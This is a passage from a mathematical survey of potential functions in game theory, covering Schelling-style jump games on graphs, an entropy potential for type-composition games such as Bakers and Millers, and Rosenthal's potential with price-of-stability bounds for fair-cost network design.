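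Φ can fail to decrease only if the weight rises by ⅓ at the old node and falls by exactly ⅓ at the new one. This requires the mover to have one friend and one enemy at each node. Its utility would then be ½ both before and after the jump, so it would have no reason to move. Every improving jump therefore lowers Φ, and by at least ⅓, since all the weights are multiples of ⅓.

Any weight strictly between ½ and 1 would also work. The weight must exceed ½ because an isolated agent gains by moving to a node between a friend and an enemy, which changes Φ by 1 − 2*c*. It must be below 1 because an agent with one friend and one enemy gains by moving to a node where it has only a friend, which changes Φ by *c* − 1.

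Chauhan and colleagues proved the result earlier for rings, using a similar function. They also give weight 1 to unlike edges and 0 to like ones, but they give ⅓ to edges with one empty end and 0 to edges with two. On a ring, this function differs from that of Elkind and colleagues only by a constant. Each empty node has two edges, so the number of edges with one empty end, plus twice the number with two, equals twice the number of empty nodes. Giving both kinds of edge weight ⅔, as Elkind and colleagues do, therefore yields the same total, up to a constant, as giving weight ⅓ to the first kind and 0 to the second.

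The two functions differ on a row, because its end nodes have only one edge. Suppose six houses in a row hold red, empty, red, empty, blue and blue. If the red agent in house 1 jumps to house 4, it gains a red neighbour and a blue one, and its cost falls from 1 to ½. The jump leaves the total at 4/3 under the ring weights, but lowers it from 8/3 to 7/3 when every edge with an empty end weighs ⅔.

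The agents in Chauhan and colleagues' game have a tolerance threshold. A jump that lowers the cost of such an agent always raises its share of like neighbours, so any potential for agents without a threshold also works for agents with one.

### How tolerant agents must be on denser graphs

No value of *c* works for agents without a threshold once nodes can have three neighbours. As before, an isolated agent gains by moving to a node between a friend and an enemy, so *c* must exceed ½. But an agent with two friends and one enemy gains by moving to a node where its only neighbour is a friend, because its share of friends rises from ⅔ to 1. This move changes Φ by 2*c* − 1, so *c* must also be below ½.

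A low threshold removes this conflict, because an agent with two friends may then be content to stay. Echzell and colleagues consider graphs on which every node has Δ neighbours, and agents who compare their own type with all others combined. They prove that every sequence of improving jumps ends if the threshold τ is at most 2/Δ.

Like Chauhan and colleagues, they give weight 0 to edges with two empty ends. The weight of an edge with one empty end can be any number between ½ − 1/(2Δ) and ½. On a ring, where Δ is 2, this range is ¼ to ½, which includes the ⅓ that Chauhan and colleagues use. If instead all edges with at least one empty end have the same weight *c*, the range for *c* is twice as large, from 1 − 1/Δ to 1. One like neighbour then outweighs Δ − 1 unlike ones.

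The proof first uses the threshold to show that an agent with two or more like neighbours does not move, because its share is at least 2/Δ and it is therefore content. So a mover has at most one like neighbour before it moves. It has at least one afterwards, because it never moves to a node where its share would be zero. Its number of like neighbours therefore either rises or stays the same.

If the number of like neighbours rises, the first part of the formula for ΔΦ could still be positive, because the new home may have many more unlike neighbours. But the new home has at least one like neighbour, so at most Δ − 1 neighbours there are unlike the mover. ΔΦ is therefore at most (1 − *c*)(Δ − 1) − *c*, which is negative when *c* exceeds 1 − 1/Δ. If the number of like neighbours stays the same, the mover's share of like neighbours can rise only if it has fewer unlike neighbours. Φ then falls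 because *c* is below 1.

Echzell and colleagues state the theorem for regular graphs, but when every edge with an empty end weighs *c*, the argument requires only that no node has more than Δ neighbours, so it also covers irregular graphs. On grids, with or without joined borders, the argument guarantees that jumps end for thresholds up to ½ if cells have at most four neighbours, and up to ¼ if they have at most eight. Swaps on regular graphs are guaranteed to end without any limit on the threshold.

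The bound is tight, because for every threshold above 2/Δ, Echzell and colleagues construct a Δ-regular graph with an improvement cycle. The cycle begins with a discontented agent that has two like neighbours and Δ − 2 unlike ones. It jumps to a node where its only neighbour is like it, which leaves one of its old neighbours isolated. The isolated agent jumps to a node with one like neighbour and Δ − 2 unlike ones, and the arrangement then has the same pattern as at the start, with the agents in different roles. For any *c*, the first jump changes Φ by *c* − (1 − *c*)(Δ − 2) and the second by the opposite amount. Two more jumps of the same kind complete the cycle, so neither Φ nor any other function can be a potential.

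No threshold τ between 0 and 1 guarantees that moves into empty homes end on every graph. For any such τ, Echzell and colleagues build a graph with one empty node and a cycle in which, at each step, only one agent can improve and it has only one way to do so, so agents who enter the cycle can never leave it. The lower the threshold, the more neighbours some nodes in the construction must have, because moves always end when τ is at most 2/Δ. By contrast, swaps between two types must end on every graph if τ is at most ½.

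Echzell and colleagues also study agents who compare their own type only with the largest other group nearby. They prove that jumps end in this version if τ is at most 1/Δ. A single like neighbour is then enough to make an agent content, so only agents without one move. A mover has no like neighbours to leave behind and gains at least one in its new home. Each jump therefore reduces the number of agents without a like neighbour, so this number is a potential, and each agent jumps at most once. The cycle for thresholds above 2/Δ also exists in this version, so only the range between 1/Δ and 2/Δ is unsettled.

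### Agents who seek difference

*Diversity-Seeking Jump Games in Networks* (Narayanan, Sabbagh and Voudouris, 2023) studies agents whose utility is the share of their neighbours who belong to other types. An agent with no neighbours has the lowest possible utility in both this game and the usual one, so this game is not simply the reverse of the usual one.

The formula for ΔΦ still applies if we call agents of different types friends and agents of the same type enemies. Like edges then weigh 1 and unlike edges weigh 0. Elkind and colleagues' proof allows any mutual friendships, so it shows that this game also has a potential on every graph whose nodes have at most two neighbours. Narayanan and colleagues prove this case separately. An edge with an empty end must weigh more than ½, for the same reason as before, although they state that any weight between 0 and 1 works.

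They also prove that the game has a potential on any regular graph with exactly one empty node. Let δ be the common degree. The mover has δ neighbours both before and after the jump if its old home is not next to the empty node, and δ − 1 both times if it is. Since this number does not change, the mover's share of unlike neighbours rises only if it gains some unlike neighbours and loses the same number of like ones. The number of like edges then falls by that amount. The weight of an empty edge does not matter because the single empty node always has δ edges. The same argument works for agents who seek similarity, with the number of unlike edges as the potential.

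The argument fails when more nodes are empty, because the mover's number of neighbours can change. For every δ of at least four, Narayanan and colleagues give a δ-regular graph with δ empty nodes on which agents can cycle. When δ is four, a red agent's share of unlike neighbours first rises from 0 to ½, then a blue agent's rises from ¾ to 1, and then the red agent's rises from ⅔ to ¾. Three more jumps follow with the colours reversed. The red agent has one like neighbour before and after its second jump and gains only because its unlike neighbours increase from two to three, so the number of like edges stays the same. The paper leaves open whether cycles are possible on 3-regular graphs, or on 4-regular graphs with two or three empty nodes.

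On an irregular graph, a single empty node can be enough for a cycle. Narayanan and colleagues give an example on a tree with two types. But if every agent can move, an equilibrium exists on every tree, whereas agents who seek similarity may have none. With one empty node, the construction is short:

1. Choose a node of degree one as the root and leave it empty. Number the levels of the tree by their distance from the root.
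2. Line up the agents by type. Fill the odd levels from the deepest one upwards, ending with the root's only neighbour. Suppose the agent placed there is red.
3. Fill the even levels with the remaining agents, from level 2 downwards.

For each type other than red, the agents are either all on odd levels or all on even levels. Neighbours are on adjacent levels, so these agents have only neighbours of other types and cannot do better. Some red agents may have red neighbours, but they would not gain by moving to the empty root, since its only neighbour is red.

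On some trees, including spiders with one empty node, agents always reach an equilibrium by improving jumps. A spider is a tree in which only one node, the centre, has three or more neighbours. A weighted edge count falls with every improving jump that avoids the centre, but it can rise when an agent enters or leaves the centre. Because each agent who enters must leave before another can enter, Narayanan and colleagues add up the changes over a whole visit, including those from other agents' jumps during it. They show that a visit never increases the count overall, and that the count cannot stay the same over every visit in a cycle. Agents who seek similarity, by contrast, can cycle on a spider.

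Equilibria of the difference-seeking game cannot be very bad when the *k* types are of equal size. Suppose an empty node has at least two neighbours with agents, and a share *p* of these agents are of some type. Any agent of that type could get a utility of at least 1 − *p* by jumping there, so in an equilibrium it must already have at least that much. The shares of the *k* types add up to 1 and the types are of equal size, so the average utility is at least 1 − 1/*k*. If the empty node has only one neighbour with an agent, all agents of the other types must already have utility 1, which gives the same bound. The best possible total utility is therefore at most *k*/(*k* − 1) times that of the worst equilibrium. This bound is 2 for two types and approaches 1 as the number of types grows.

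These results depend on agents always preferring a larger share of unlike neighbours. *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* (Friedrich, Lenzner and colleagues, 2023) shows that when agents prefer a particular mix, their moves can cycle even on a ring.

### Agents who seek variety

An agent can have only unlike neighbours who all belong to one type. A variety-seeking agent, whose utility is the number of other types around it, wants its neighbours to differ from each other as well. Swaps between such agents always have a potential. Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues (2025), in *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs*, find four conditions under which jumps also have a potential:

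- there are only two types;
- exactly one node is empty;
- no node has more than two neighbours;
- every node has three neighbours and exactly two nodes are empty.

With two types, an agent's utility is 1 if it has an unlike neighbour and 0 if it does not, so an agent jumps only to raise its utility from 0 to 1. Any neighbours it has before the jump are of its own type, so none of them loses utility when it leaves. Its new neighbours don't lose utility either, and some may gain their first unlike neighbour. Total utility therefore rises by at least 1 with each jump, so the negative of total utility is a potential, as is the number of agents without an unlike neighbour. This argument holds on any graph and with any number of empty nodes.

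With more types, a mover may already have neighbours of other types, and these can lose utility when it leaves. The proof for one empty node therefore uses the number of types around that node. Suppose a red agent with *x* other types around it jumps to the empty node. It gains only if at least *x* + 1 types other than red surround that node. After the jump, the agent's old node is empty and has at most *x* + 1 types around it, the original *x* and perhaps red. The number of types around the empty node therefore never rises.

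This number can stay the same only if the mover leaves a red neighbour behind and the new home had no red neighbours. The jump then removes at least one like edge and creates none. So if we rank arrangements first by the number of types around the empty node and then by the number of like edges, every improving jump lowers the rank. Narayanan and colleagues prove the result by induction, but their lemma about these type counts gives this potential directly.

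When no node has more than two neighbours, the potential combines the number of unlike edges with a count of certain empty nodes. Let *U* be the number of unlike edges and *Z* the number of empty nodes whose two neighbours are agents of different types. Narayanan and colleagues' potential is equivalent to

Φ = *Z* − 2*U*.

*Z* is the number of empty nodes that could still give some agent a utility of 2. As with two types, the proof is written for a red agent that jumps, with separate cases for its utility before the jump.

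Suppose its utility was 0. Its old home had no unlike edges and the new one has at least one, so *U* rises by at least 1. *Z* rises by at most 1. The old home is not counted, because only red agents can be next to it. The new home has an unlike neighbour and at most one other neighbour, which, if empty, may now have neighbours of two types. Φ therefore falls by at least 1.

Suppose instead that its utility rises from 1 to 2. The new home then lies between two agents of different types, neither of them red. Filling it adds two unlike edges and removes one node from *Z*. The change at the old home depends on how many unlike neighbours the mover had there.

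- If it had one unlike neighbour, the jump removes one unlike edge, so *U* rises by 1 overall. The old home may now be an empty node between two types, which would cancel the reduction in *Z*. Φ falls by at least 2.
- If it had two unlike neighbours, they must belong to the same type, since its utility was only 1. The jump removes two unlike edges, so *U* does not change. But the old home now lies between two agents of the same type and does not count towards *Z*. *Z* therefore falls by at least 1, and so does Φ.

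In both cases, other empty nodes next to the old home lose a red neighbour, which can only lower *Z*. The second case shows why counting unlike edges alone is not enough, because the mover gains while the count stays the same.

For 3-regular graphs with two empty nodes, the potential is

Φ = 2(*T* + *M*) + *B*.

Here *T* adds up the number of types around each empty node, *M* is the number of like edges, and *B* is 1 if the two empty nodes are neighbours and 0 otherwise. *B* matters when an agent jumps to a node next to the other empty node, because its arrival may add a type around that empty node and cancel an improvement elsewhere in *T* or *M*. Such a jump also lowers *B* from 1 to 0, unless the agent's old home is also next to the other empty node.

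A third empty node makes a cycle possible on a 3-regular graph. In Narayanan and colleagues' example, a red agent whose neighbours are all blue jumps to a node where it has neighbours of two other types. This leaves a blue agent with only green neighbours, so it jumps too. A green agent then has only red neighbours, and it also jumps. The red agent now has neighbours of only one type again, so it returns to its first node. The blue and green agents then return to theirs, which completes the cycle after six jumps. Each jump raises the mover's utility from 1 to 2.

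The graph in this example is a cylinder, which is two rings with an edge between each pair of matching nodes. Narayanan and colleagues construct an equilibrium for variety-seeking agents on every cylinder, on every tree, and on grids with opposite borders joined. The game therefore has an equilibrium, but agents who keep making improving jumps may never reach it.

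## An entropy potential for agents who share a location

Unlike Schelling's model, where each node holds one agent, the games in this section let any number of agents choose the same location, such as a school or a market. Each agent cares about the mix of types at its location. A bipartite graph has a node for each agent and each location, with an edge joining an agent to each location it may use. For example, a family might have edges only to nearby schools.

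Alimi and colleagues call these type-composition games. An agent's ratio is the number of agents at its location, including itself, divided by the number of those agents who are of its type. If a market has five bakers and seven millers, a baker's ratio is 12/5 and a miller's is 12/7. Agents who prefer their own type want a low ratio, and agents who prefer other types want a high one. The lowest possible ratio is 1, for an agent who is alone or only with its own type.

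### Why a head count is not enough

Rosenthal's potential for congestion games is the sum of the costs that agents would incur on arrival if they arrived at each location one at a time. This sum must not depend on the order of arrival, and it doesn't if costs depend only on how many agents are present, because the first to arrive then incurs the cost for one user and the second incurs the cost for two, whoever they are.

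When agents' costs depend on their types, the sum of their costs on arrival depends on the order in which they arrive. Suppose two bakers and a miller share a location, and an agent's cost is its own type's share of the agents present. If both bakers arrive before the miller, the costs on arrival are 1, 1 and ⅓, which add up to 2⅓. If the miller arrives between the bakers, they are 1, ½ and ⅔, for a total of 2⅙.

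A similar problem arises when agents differ in size, so that they contribute unequally to congestion. In *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players*, Dupont, Petit and Séguret (2026) show that a potential then generally fails to exist in games with very large populations, such as drivers who need different amounts of energy and choose where to charge their cars. Under fairly mild conditions these games still have a pure equilibrium, but the proof needs a fixed-point theorem.

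### Multiplying instead of adding

In the example with two bakers and a miller, the product of the costs on arrival is ⅓ in either order, as 1 × 1 × ⅓ or 1 × ½ × ⅔. For any group, the product is the same in every order of arrival, because the *k*-th agent of a type to arrive has a share with numerator *k*, and the *m*-th agent overall has a share with denominator *m*. If a location ends up with *n* agents, of whom n₁ are of type 1, n₂ of type 2 and so on up to type *q*, the product is n₁! n₂! … n_q! / n!.

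Turned upside down, this fraction is a multinomial coefficient. It counts the ways to line up the agents at the location if agents of the same type look identical. Alimi and colleagues take its logarithm and add up the results:

E = the sum over all locations of log( n! / (n₁! n₂! … n_q!) ).

Suppose an agent leaves a location with *n* agents, *m* of them of its own type, for one with *N* agents, *M* of them of its own type. At the old location, n! becomes (n − 1)! and m! becomes (m − 1)!, while the other factorials stay the same. Almost everything cancels, and the fraction inside the logarithm is simply multiplied by *m*/*n*. At the new location, the same cancellation multiplies the fraction by (N + 1)/(M + 1). So

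ΔE = log( (N + 1)/(M + 1) ) − log( n/m ).

These two terms are the logarithms of the mover's new and old ratios. If agents prefer their own type and their cost is the logarithm of their ratio, *E* is an exact potential. If they prefer other types, reversing the sign of the cost makes −*E* an exact potential. Taking logarithms does not change which moves benefit an agent, so the same functions are ordinal potentials for costs based on the ratio itself. Alimi and colleagues disclose that they used ChatGPT while exploring candidate potentials, including in the work that led to this one.

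The potential requires all agents to want the same thing. If two agents choose between two locations, and one wants company while the other wants to be alone, the game is again matching pennies.

### The link to entropy

Shannon entropy measures how hard it is to guess the type of an agent picked at random. If the types have shares p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy *H* is −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …). It is zero when everyone is of the same type and highest when all types are equally common. For a large group of *n* agents, the logarithm of the number of line-ups is close to *nH*. With 500 bakers and 700 millers, for example, the logarithm is about 811 and *nH* is about 815. *E* is therefore roughly the sum of the entropies at all locations, each weighted by the number of agents there. Agents who prefer their own type lower *E*, and agents who prefer other types raise it.

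The approximation cannot replace *E*. Suppose a baker who shares a location with one miller moves to a location with nine bakers and eleven millers. The baker's ratio rises from 2 to 2.1, and *E* rises by log 1.05, or about 0.05. But the weighted entropy falls by about 0.62, because only the miller remains at the old location.

### Eight bakers and ten millers

In the Bakers and Millers game, a baker wants many millers to buy flour from and few competing bakers, while a miller wants many bakers to sell to and few competing millers. An agent's utility is the number of agents of the other type at its location divided by the number of its own type. This utility is 1 less than the agent's ratio, so agents want a high ratio and the potential is Φ = −*E*.

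An example from Alimi and colleagues has eight bakers and ten millers. Five bakers and seven millers are at location *v*, and three of each are at *w*. If a baker moves from *w* to *v*, its utility rises from 3/3 to 7/6, so its ratio rises from 2 to 13/6. The number of line-ups at *v* rises from 792 to 1,716, while the number at *w* falls from 20 to 10. Their product rises from 15,840 to 17,160. The product and the baker's ratio both rise by a factor of 13/12, and Φ falls by log(13/12), or about 0.08.

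The baker's departure leaves a millers' surplus at *w*, so a miller now gains by leaving too. If bakers and millers continue to take turns, *w* empties after six moves:

| Who moves from *w* to *v* | Mover's utility | Bakers and millers at *v* | Bakers and millers at *w* | Product of line-ups | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 5 and 7 | 3 and 3 | 15,840 | −9.67 |
| baker | 1 → 7/6 | 6 and 7 | 2 and 3 | 17,160 | −9.75 |
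| miller | 2/3 → 3/4 | 6 and 8 | 2 and 2 | 18,018 | −9.80 |
| baker | 1 → 8/7 | 7 and 8 | 1 and 2 | 19,305 | −9.87 |
| miller | 1/2 → 7/9 | 7 and 9 | 1 and 1 | 22,880 | −10.04 |
| baker | 1 → 9/8 | 8 and 9 | 0 and 1 | 24,310 | −10.10 |
| miller | 0 → 4/5 | 8 and 10 | 0 and 0 | 43,758 | −10.69 |

No arrangement has a lower potential than the last one, because putting a line-up at *v* in front of a line-up at *w* gives a line-up of all 18 agents, and there are only 43,758 such line-ups.

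The agents could also have stopped much earlier. If a miller instead moves first, from *v* to *w*, its utility rises from 5/7 to 3/4 and Φ falls only to −9.69. This leaves five bakers and six millers at *v* and three bakers and four millers at *w*, and nobody can gain by moving. A third equilibrium has four bakers and five millers at each location.

*Fractional Hedonic Games* (2017) defines the game for any number of types and considers moves by groups. It shows that every coalition has the same mix of types as the whole population if and only if no group can regroup so that some members gain and none lose. Of the three equilibria, the one with everyone at *v* and the one with two equal halves are stable in this stricter sense.

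### When both sides face restrictions

If every agent can use every location, an equilibrium is easy to find, because nobody wants to leave when all are in one place. That is no help if some agents cannot get there. Krogmann, Lenzner and Skopalik (2025), in *The Bakers and Millers Game with Restricted Locations*, let millers go anywhere but give each baker its own list of permitted locations. They construct an equilibrium in three steps:

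1. Find the location that the most unplaced bakers can use, place all of them there, and repeat with the remaining bakers and locations.
2. Add the millers one at a time, each at the location that is best for it at that point.
3. Hold the millers fixed and rearrange the bakers to optimise Rosenthal's potential.

Rosenthal's potential works in the last step because, with the millers fixed, a baker's utility depends only on how many bakers share its location. The hard part of the proof is showing that the rearrangement gives no miller a reason to move. The construction relies on millers being free to go anywhere. Krogmann and colleagues left open the case of restricted millers and whether a potential exists.

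The entropy potential settles both questions. The formula for Δ*E* holds for a move between any two locations, and removing edges from the bipartite graph only rules out some moves. A sequence of improving moves therefore always ends in an equilibrium, whichever locations are closed to bakers, millers or both.

An equilibrium can still leave most bakers without a miller. Krogmann and colleagues measure the quality of an equilibrium by the number of bakers who have a miller at their location. Suppose there is one miller, and each baker can use either a common market or its own private location. If every baker is at its private location and the miller is with one of them, only one baker has a miller and nobody gains by moving, although all the bakers would have a miller if everyone met at the market. But when only bakers face restrictions, the best equilibrium always gives a miller to more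 than half as many bakers as the best possible arrangement does.

Krogmann and colleagues give an improvement cycle in which bakers have different weights and all millers have the same weight, so that version has no potential. The product of the shares on arrival then depends on the order in which agents arrive, as the sum did before.

### Agents who prefer their own type

*Strategic Resource Selection with Homophilic Agents* (Gadea Harder, Krogmann and colleagues, 2023) considers agents of two types who want to share a location with their own type, such as football fans choosing a pub. The agents have a tolerance threshold τ, as in Schelling's model. The paper proves that improving moves always end if τ is at most ½. It conjectures the same for higher thresholds, but guarantees only an arrangement in which no agent can more than double its utility by moving.

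Each agent's cost is the share of agents at its location who are of the other type. Total cost is not a potential for this game. Suppose two red and three blue agents share one location, and another blue agent is alone at a second. If a red agent moves to the second location, its cost falls from 3/5 to 1/2, but total cost rises from 2.4 to 2.5. The same move lowers *E* from log 10 to log 8.

With or without a threshold, every improving move in this game raises the mover's share of its own type and so lowers its ratio. *E* is therefore a potential for every τ, which proves the conjecture. Alimi and colleagues point out that the argument also covers more than two types.

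Gadea Harder and colleagues also study agents who know the current shares at each location but not the head counts, so they cannot foresee the effect of their own arrival. If two locations each have one red and one blue agent, such agents see a share of ½ everywhere and don't move. A fully informed red agent would move, because its arrival would raise the red share at the other location to ⅔. An agent's arrival never lowers its own type's share, so any move that looks like an improvement to the less informed agents is one, and *E* is a potential for them too.

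When agents have no threshold, the best possible total utility is at most twice that of any equilibrium, because the average utility is at least ½ in every arrangement. At each location, every agent in the minority can be paired with one in the majority. The utilities in each pair add up to 1, and any agents left over are in the majority and have a utility of at least ½.

### How many moves it takes

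With *n* agents of *q* types, there are at most qⁿ line-ups, so *E* lies between 0 and *n* log *q*. An agent's old and new ratios are both fractions of whole numbers no larger than *n*. If they differ, the larger is at least (1 + 1/n²) times the smaller, so each improving move changes *E* by at least log(1 + 1/n²), which is at least 1/(n² + 1). The number of improving moves is therefore at most (n² + 1)*n* log *q*. This bound grows in proportion to n³ log *q* and does not depend on the number of locations.

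The bound for the eight bakers and ten millers is 4,054 moves, far more than the six in the table. For the less informed agents who prefer their own type, Gadea Harder and colleagues had a bound proportional to n⁵, and the entropy potential reduces this to n³.

### Agents who want a particular mix

*E* does not help when some agents want to raise their ratio and others want to lower it, which can happen when all agents have the same ideal mix. Zeiler (2025) gives an example in *Stability in Single-Peaked Strategic Resource Selection Games* where the ideal is an even split. Two locations each have two red agents who cannot leave. A fifth red agent and one blue agent can use either location.

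When these two are together, blue agents make up a quarter of the location. The blue agent moves away because blue agents would then make up a third of the other location, which is closer to a half. This leaves the red agent with only red agents, the worst possible mix for it, so it follows, and the game therefore has no equilibrium.

At most four agents can use each location in this example. Zeiler shows that the example works whenever the ideal share of one's own type is above 3/11 and at most ½, but leaves lower ideals open. If the ideal is 3/11 or less, agents like a share of ¼, the smallest possible here, at least as much as ⅓, and they like larger shares less and less. Every improving move then lowers the mover's share of its own type and raises its ratio, so −*E* is a potential and improving moves always end.

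### Why overlapping neighbourhoods break the cancellation

Agents at the same location belong to the same group, so one term in *E* describes the mix for all of them. On a general graph, the neighbourhoods of neighbouring agents usually overlap only partly.

Suppose red agents take houses 1 and 3 in a row of three and a blue agent takes house 2. On arrival, each agent works out its own type's share among itself and its neighbours. If the houses fill from left to right, these shares are 1, ½ and ½, with product ¼. If the blue agent comes last, they are 1, 1 and ⅓, with product ⅓. The product now depends on the order of arrival, so the arrangement alone does not determine it.

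Giving every node a term for the mix around it would not repair the potential. When a red agent left its node, the factorials in each neighbour's term would cancel to leave the red share around that neighbour. The total change would therefore depend on the mix around all the mover's old and new neighbours, while the mover cares only about the mix around itself.

A stubborn agent in a type-composition game is one with a single edge in the bipartite graph, so an equilibrium always exists even when some agents are stubborn. By contrast, Narayanan and colleagues show that stubborn neighbours can leave a game without any equilibrium when agents who seek difference jump between the nodes of a graph.

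## Building and sharing networks

In a congestion game, each agent chooses a set of resources, and its cost for each one depends only on how many agents use it. Robert Rosenthal showed in 1973 that if the agents are added one at a time, the sum of their costs on arrival is an exact potential for the game. This construction fails when agents care about each other's types. On a graph, the resources are usually edges, and each agent chooses a route between the two nodes it wants to connect.

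### One user at a time

Suppose each user of an edge *e* pays fₑ(x) when the edge has *x* users. If *e* has xₑ users in a given arrangement, Rosenthal's potential is

Φ = the sum over all edges of fₑ(1) + fₑ(2) + … + fₑ(xₑ).

When an agent changes its route, edges in both the old and the new route keep the same number of users, so their terms in Φ stay the same. For each edge the agent leaves, Φ loses the term fₑ(xₑ), which was the agent's cost on that edge. For each edge it joins, Φ gains the term fₑ(xₑ + 1), which is the agent's cost on that edge after the move. Φ therefore changes by exactly the change in the agent's cost.

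For example, three drivers share a road where each driver's delay is ten minutes times the number of drivers on it, so each loses 30 minutes. One of them switches to an empty road with a fixed delay of 15 minutes. The first road's contribution to Φ falls from 10 + 20 + 30 to 10 + 20, and the second road's rises from 0 to 15. Φ falls by 15, the same amount as the switching driver's delay. The other two drivers save ten minutes each, but the change in Φ does not include their savings.

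Monderer and Shapley later proved a converse, that every game with an exact potential is equivalent to a congestion game, as Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2025) recall in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*. The max-cut game is easy to convert. Two resources, one for each side of the cut, replace each edge of weight *w*. Each of the edge's two agents uses the resource for the side it chooses. A resource costs nothing if one agent uses it, and costs each agent *w* if both do.

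### Splitting the cost of an edge

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues (2008), in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*, applied Rosenthal's potential to agents who build a network together. Each agent needs a path between two nodes, and all the agents whose paths include an edge split its cost equally. With *k* users, an edge of cost *c* costs each of them *c*/*k*, so it contributes

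c(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) = cHₖ

to Φ. The harmonic number Hₖ grows slowly, roughly like the natural logarithm of *k*. H₄ is about 2.08 and H₁₀₀₀ is about 7.49.

The agents' payments cover the cost of every edge in use, so the total cost *C* counts each of these edges once. Φ counts each one between 1 and Hₙ times, where *n* is the number of agents. *C* is therefore at most Φ, and Φ is at most Hₙ*C*. If *a* is an arrangement that minimises Φ and *o* is one that minimises *C*, then

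C(*a*) ≤ Φ(*a*) ≤ Φ(*o*) ≤ HₙC(*o*).

Since *a* is an equilibrium, the price of stability is at most Hₙ.

This bound is useful even when *a* is hard to compute. If agents start at *o* and make improving moves, each move lowers Φ, so the equilibrium they reach also costs at most Hₙ times the optimum. Anshelevich and colleagues envisage a network protocol that can propose an arrangement to the agents but cannot stop them from leaving it.

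Agents who start elsewhere may do much worse. Suppose *n* agents all want to connect the same two nodes, and can use either an edge of cost 1 or an edge of cost *n*. If they all use the expensive edge, each pays 1. An agent who switched to the cheap edge alone would also pay 1, so no agent gains by switching. This equilibrium costs *n* times the optimum.

### Four agents and a shared path

The bound Hₙ is tight if edges can be one-way. In Anshelevich and colleagues' example, agents start at the same node and have different destinations. They can share a path to a junction, from which free one-way edges lead to every destination. Agent *i* can instead use a private edge of cost 1/*i*.

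With four agents and a shared path of cost 1.02, the cheapest arrangement is for everyone to share, but the agents leave one by one:

| Who leaves the shared path | Mover's cost | Total cost | Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 1.020 | 2.125 |
| agent 4 | 0.255 → 0.250 | 1.270 | 2.120 |
| agent 3 | 0.340 → 0.333 | 1.603 | 2.113 |
| agent 2 | 0.510 → 0.500 | 2.103 | 2.103 |
| agent 1 | 1.020 → 1.000 | 2.083 | 2.083 |

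There is no other equilibrium. If *m* agents share the path, at least one of them has a private edge that costs at most 1/*m*, which is less than the agent's share of 1.02/*m*. The price of stability is therefore 2.083/1.02, or about 2.04, and it approaches H₄ as the cost of the shared path approaches 1.

In other networks, the argument gives too high a value for the price of stability because the minimiser of Φ need not be the best equilibrium. Suppose two agents can share a path of cost 1 or each use a private edge of cost 0.6. Sharing is optimal, and it is an equilibrium because each agent pays only 0.5. But Φ is 1.5 when they share and 1.2 when they use the private edges, which is also an equilibrium. The minimiser of Φ therefore costs 20 per cent more than the best equilibrium.

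### Discounts, delays and unequal users

The bound Hₙ still holds if the cost of building an edge rises with the number of users, as long as each extra user adds no more than the one before. If agents also care about something that depends only on their own route, such as its length, adding each agent's term to Φ once keeps Φ an exact potential.

When edges have delays that grow with use, rather than shared building costs, the potential Φ is at most the total cost *C* instead of at least *C*. For example, if the delay on an edge equals its number of users *x*, the users' total delay is x², while the edge contributes 1 + 2 + … + *x* = x(x + 1)/2 to Φ. In this case *C* is also at most 2Φ, so the price of stability is at most 2. In general, if *C* is at most *A* times Φ and Φ is at most *B* times *C*, the price of stability is at most *AB*. When edges have both a shared building cost and a delay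 that grows linearly with use, this bound is 2Hₙ.

Anshelevich and colleagues obtain better bounds when all agents start from the same node and face only delays. For linear delays, the price of stability is at most 4/3. For any delays that increase with use, the best equilibrium costs no more than the optimum would if each agent were replaced by two.

The game no longer has a potential if agents share the cost of an edge in proportion to their use of it. Suppose an edge costs 3 and has two users, one of whom sends twice as much traffic as the other. If the lighter user arrives first, that user pays 3 on arrival and the heavier user pays 2. If the heavier user arrives first, that user pays 3 and the lighter user pays 1. The sum again depends on the order, and Anshelevich and colleagues show that no potential tracks the agents' gains in this version. The price of stability can then grow in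 proportion to *n* instead of log *n*.

### Two-way edges

The four-agent example does not work if edges are two-way. All four agents could then take the private edge of cost ¼ to agent 4's destination, and agents 1 to 3 could go back along the free edge to the junction and continue to their own destinations. The bound Hₙ still holds for undirected graphs, but the true price of stability may be far lower.

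For two agents with a common destination, Anshelevich and colleagues found the exact value, 4/3. In their example, each agent has a direct edge of cost 2 to the destination, and an edge of cost 1.02 joins the two agents' starting nodes. The optimum uses the joining edge and one direct edge, for a total of 3.02. The agent that takes the joining edge pays 1.02 plus half of 2, or 2.02, so it switches to its own direct edge, and the total rises to 4. To prove that the ratio never exceeds 4/3, they combine the inequality Φ(*a*) ≤ Φ(*o*) with the fact that, at an equilibrium, neither agent can gain by following the optimal edges to the other's starting node and sharing its route from there.

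In *An $H_{n/2}$ Upper Bound on the Price of Stability*, Mamageishvili, Mihalák and Montemezzani (2014) extend this idea to *n* agents. For an arrangement *a* that minimises Φ and any agent *i*, they construct a new arrangement in which every other agent follows the optimal network to *i*'s starting node, takes *i*'s route in *a*, and then follows the optimal network to its own destination. These agents may travel along optimal edges in the opposite direction from the agents who normally use them, so the construction needs two-way edges. Because *a* minimises Φ, the new arrangement has a potential of at least Φ(*a*), which gives one inequality for each *i*.

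The gain is easiest to see when the optimum has an edge that everyone uses. An optimal edge with *l* users carries at most *n* − *l* agents in the new arrangement if *i* is one of its users, and at most *l* if not. Averaged over all choices of *i*, its contribution per unit of cost is at most

[lHₙ₋ₗ + (n − l)Hₗ]/n.

This is largest when *l* is half of *n*, where it equals H_{n/2}. The original argument allowed up to Hₙ because all *n* agents might share an optimal edge. A weighted combination of the new inequalities and the original one shows that the price of stability is at most H_{n/2} plus an amount that vanishes as *n* grows. For large *n*, this bound is about 0.69 lower than Hₙ. With 1,000 agents, it is 6.98 instead of 7.49. The worst example that Mamageishvili and colleagues cite has a ratio of only about 2.25.

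Special cases have much better bounds:

- If all agents share a destination, *An O(log n/log log n) Upper Bound on the Price of Stability* (2008) shows that the price of stability grows no faster than log *n*/log log *n*.
- If, in addition, an agent starts at every other node, the price of stability is at most a constant. *On the Price of Stability of Undirected Multicast Games* (2016) extends the constant bound to graphs where no edge joins two nodes without agents.
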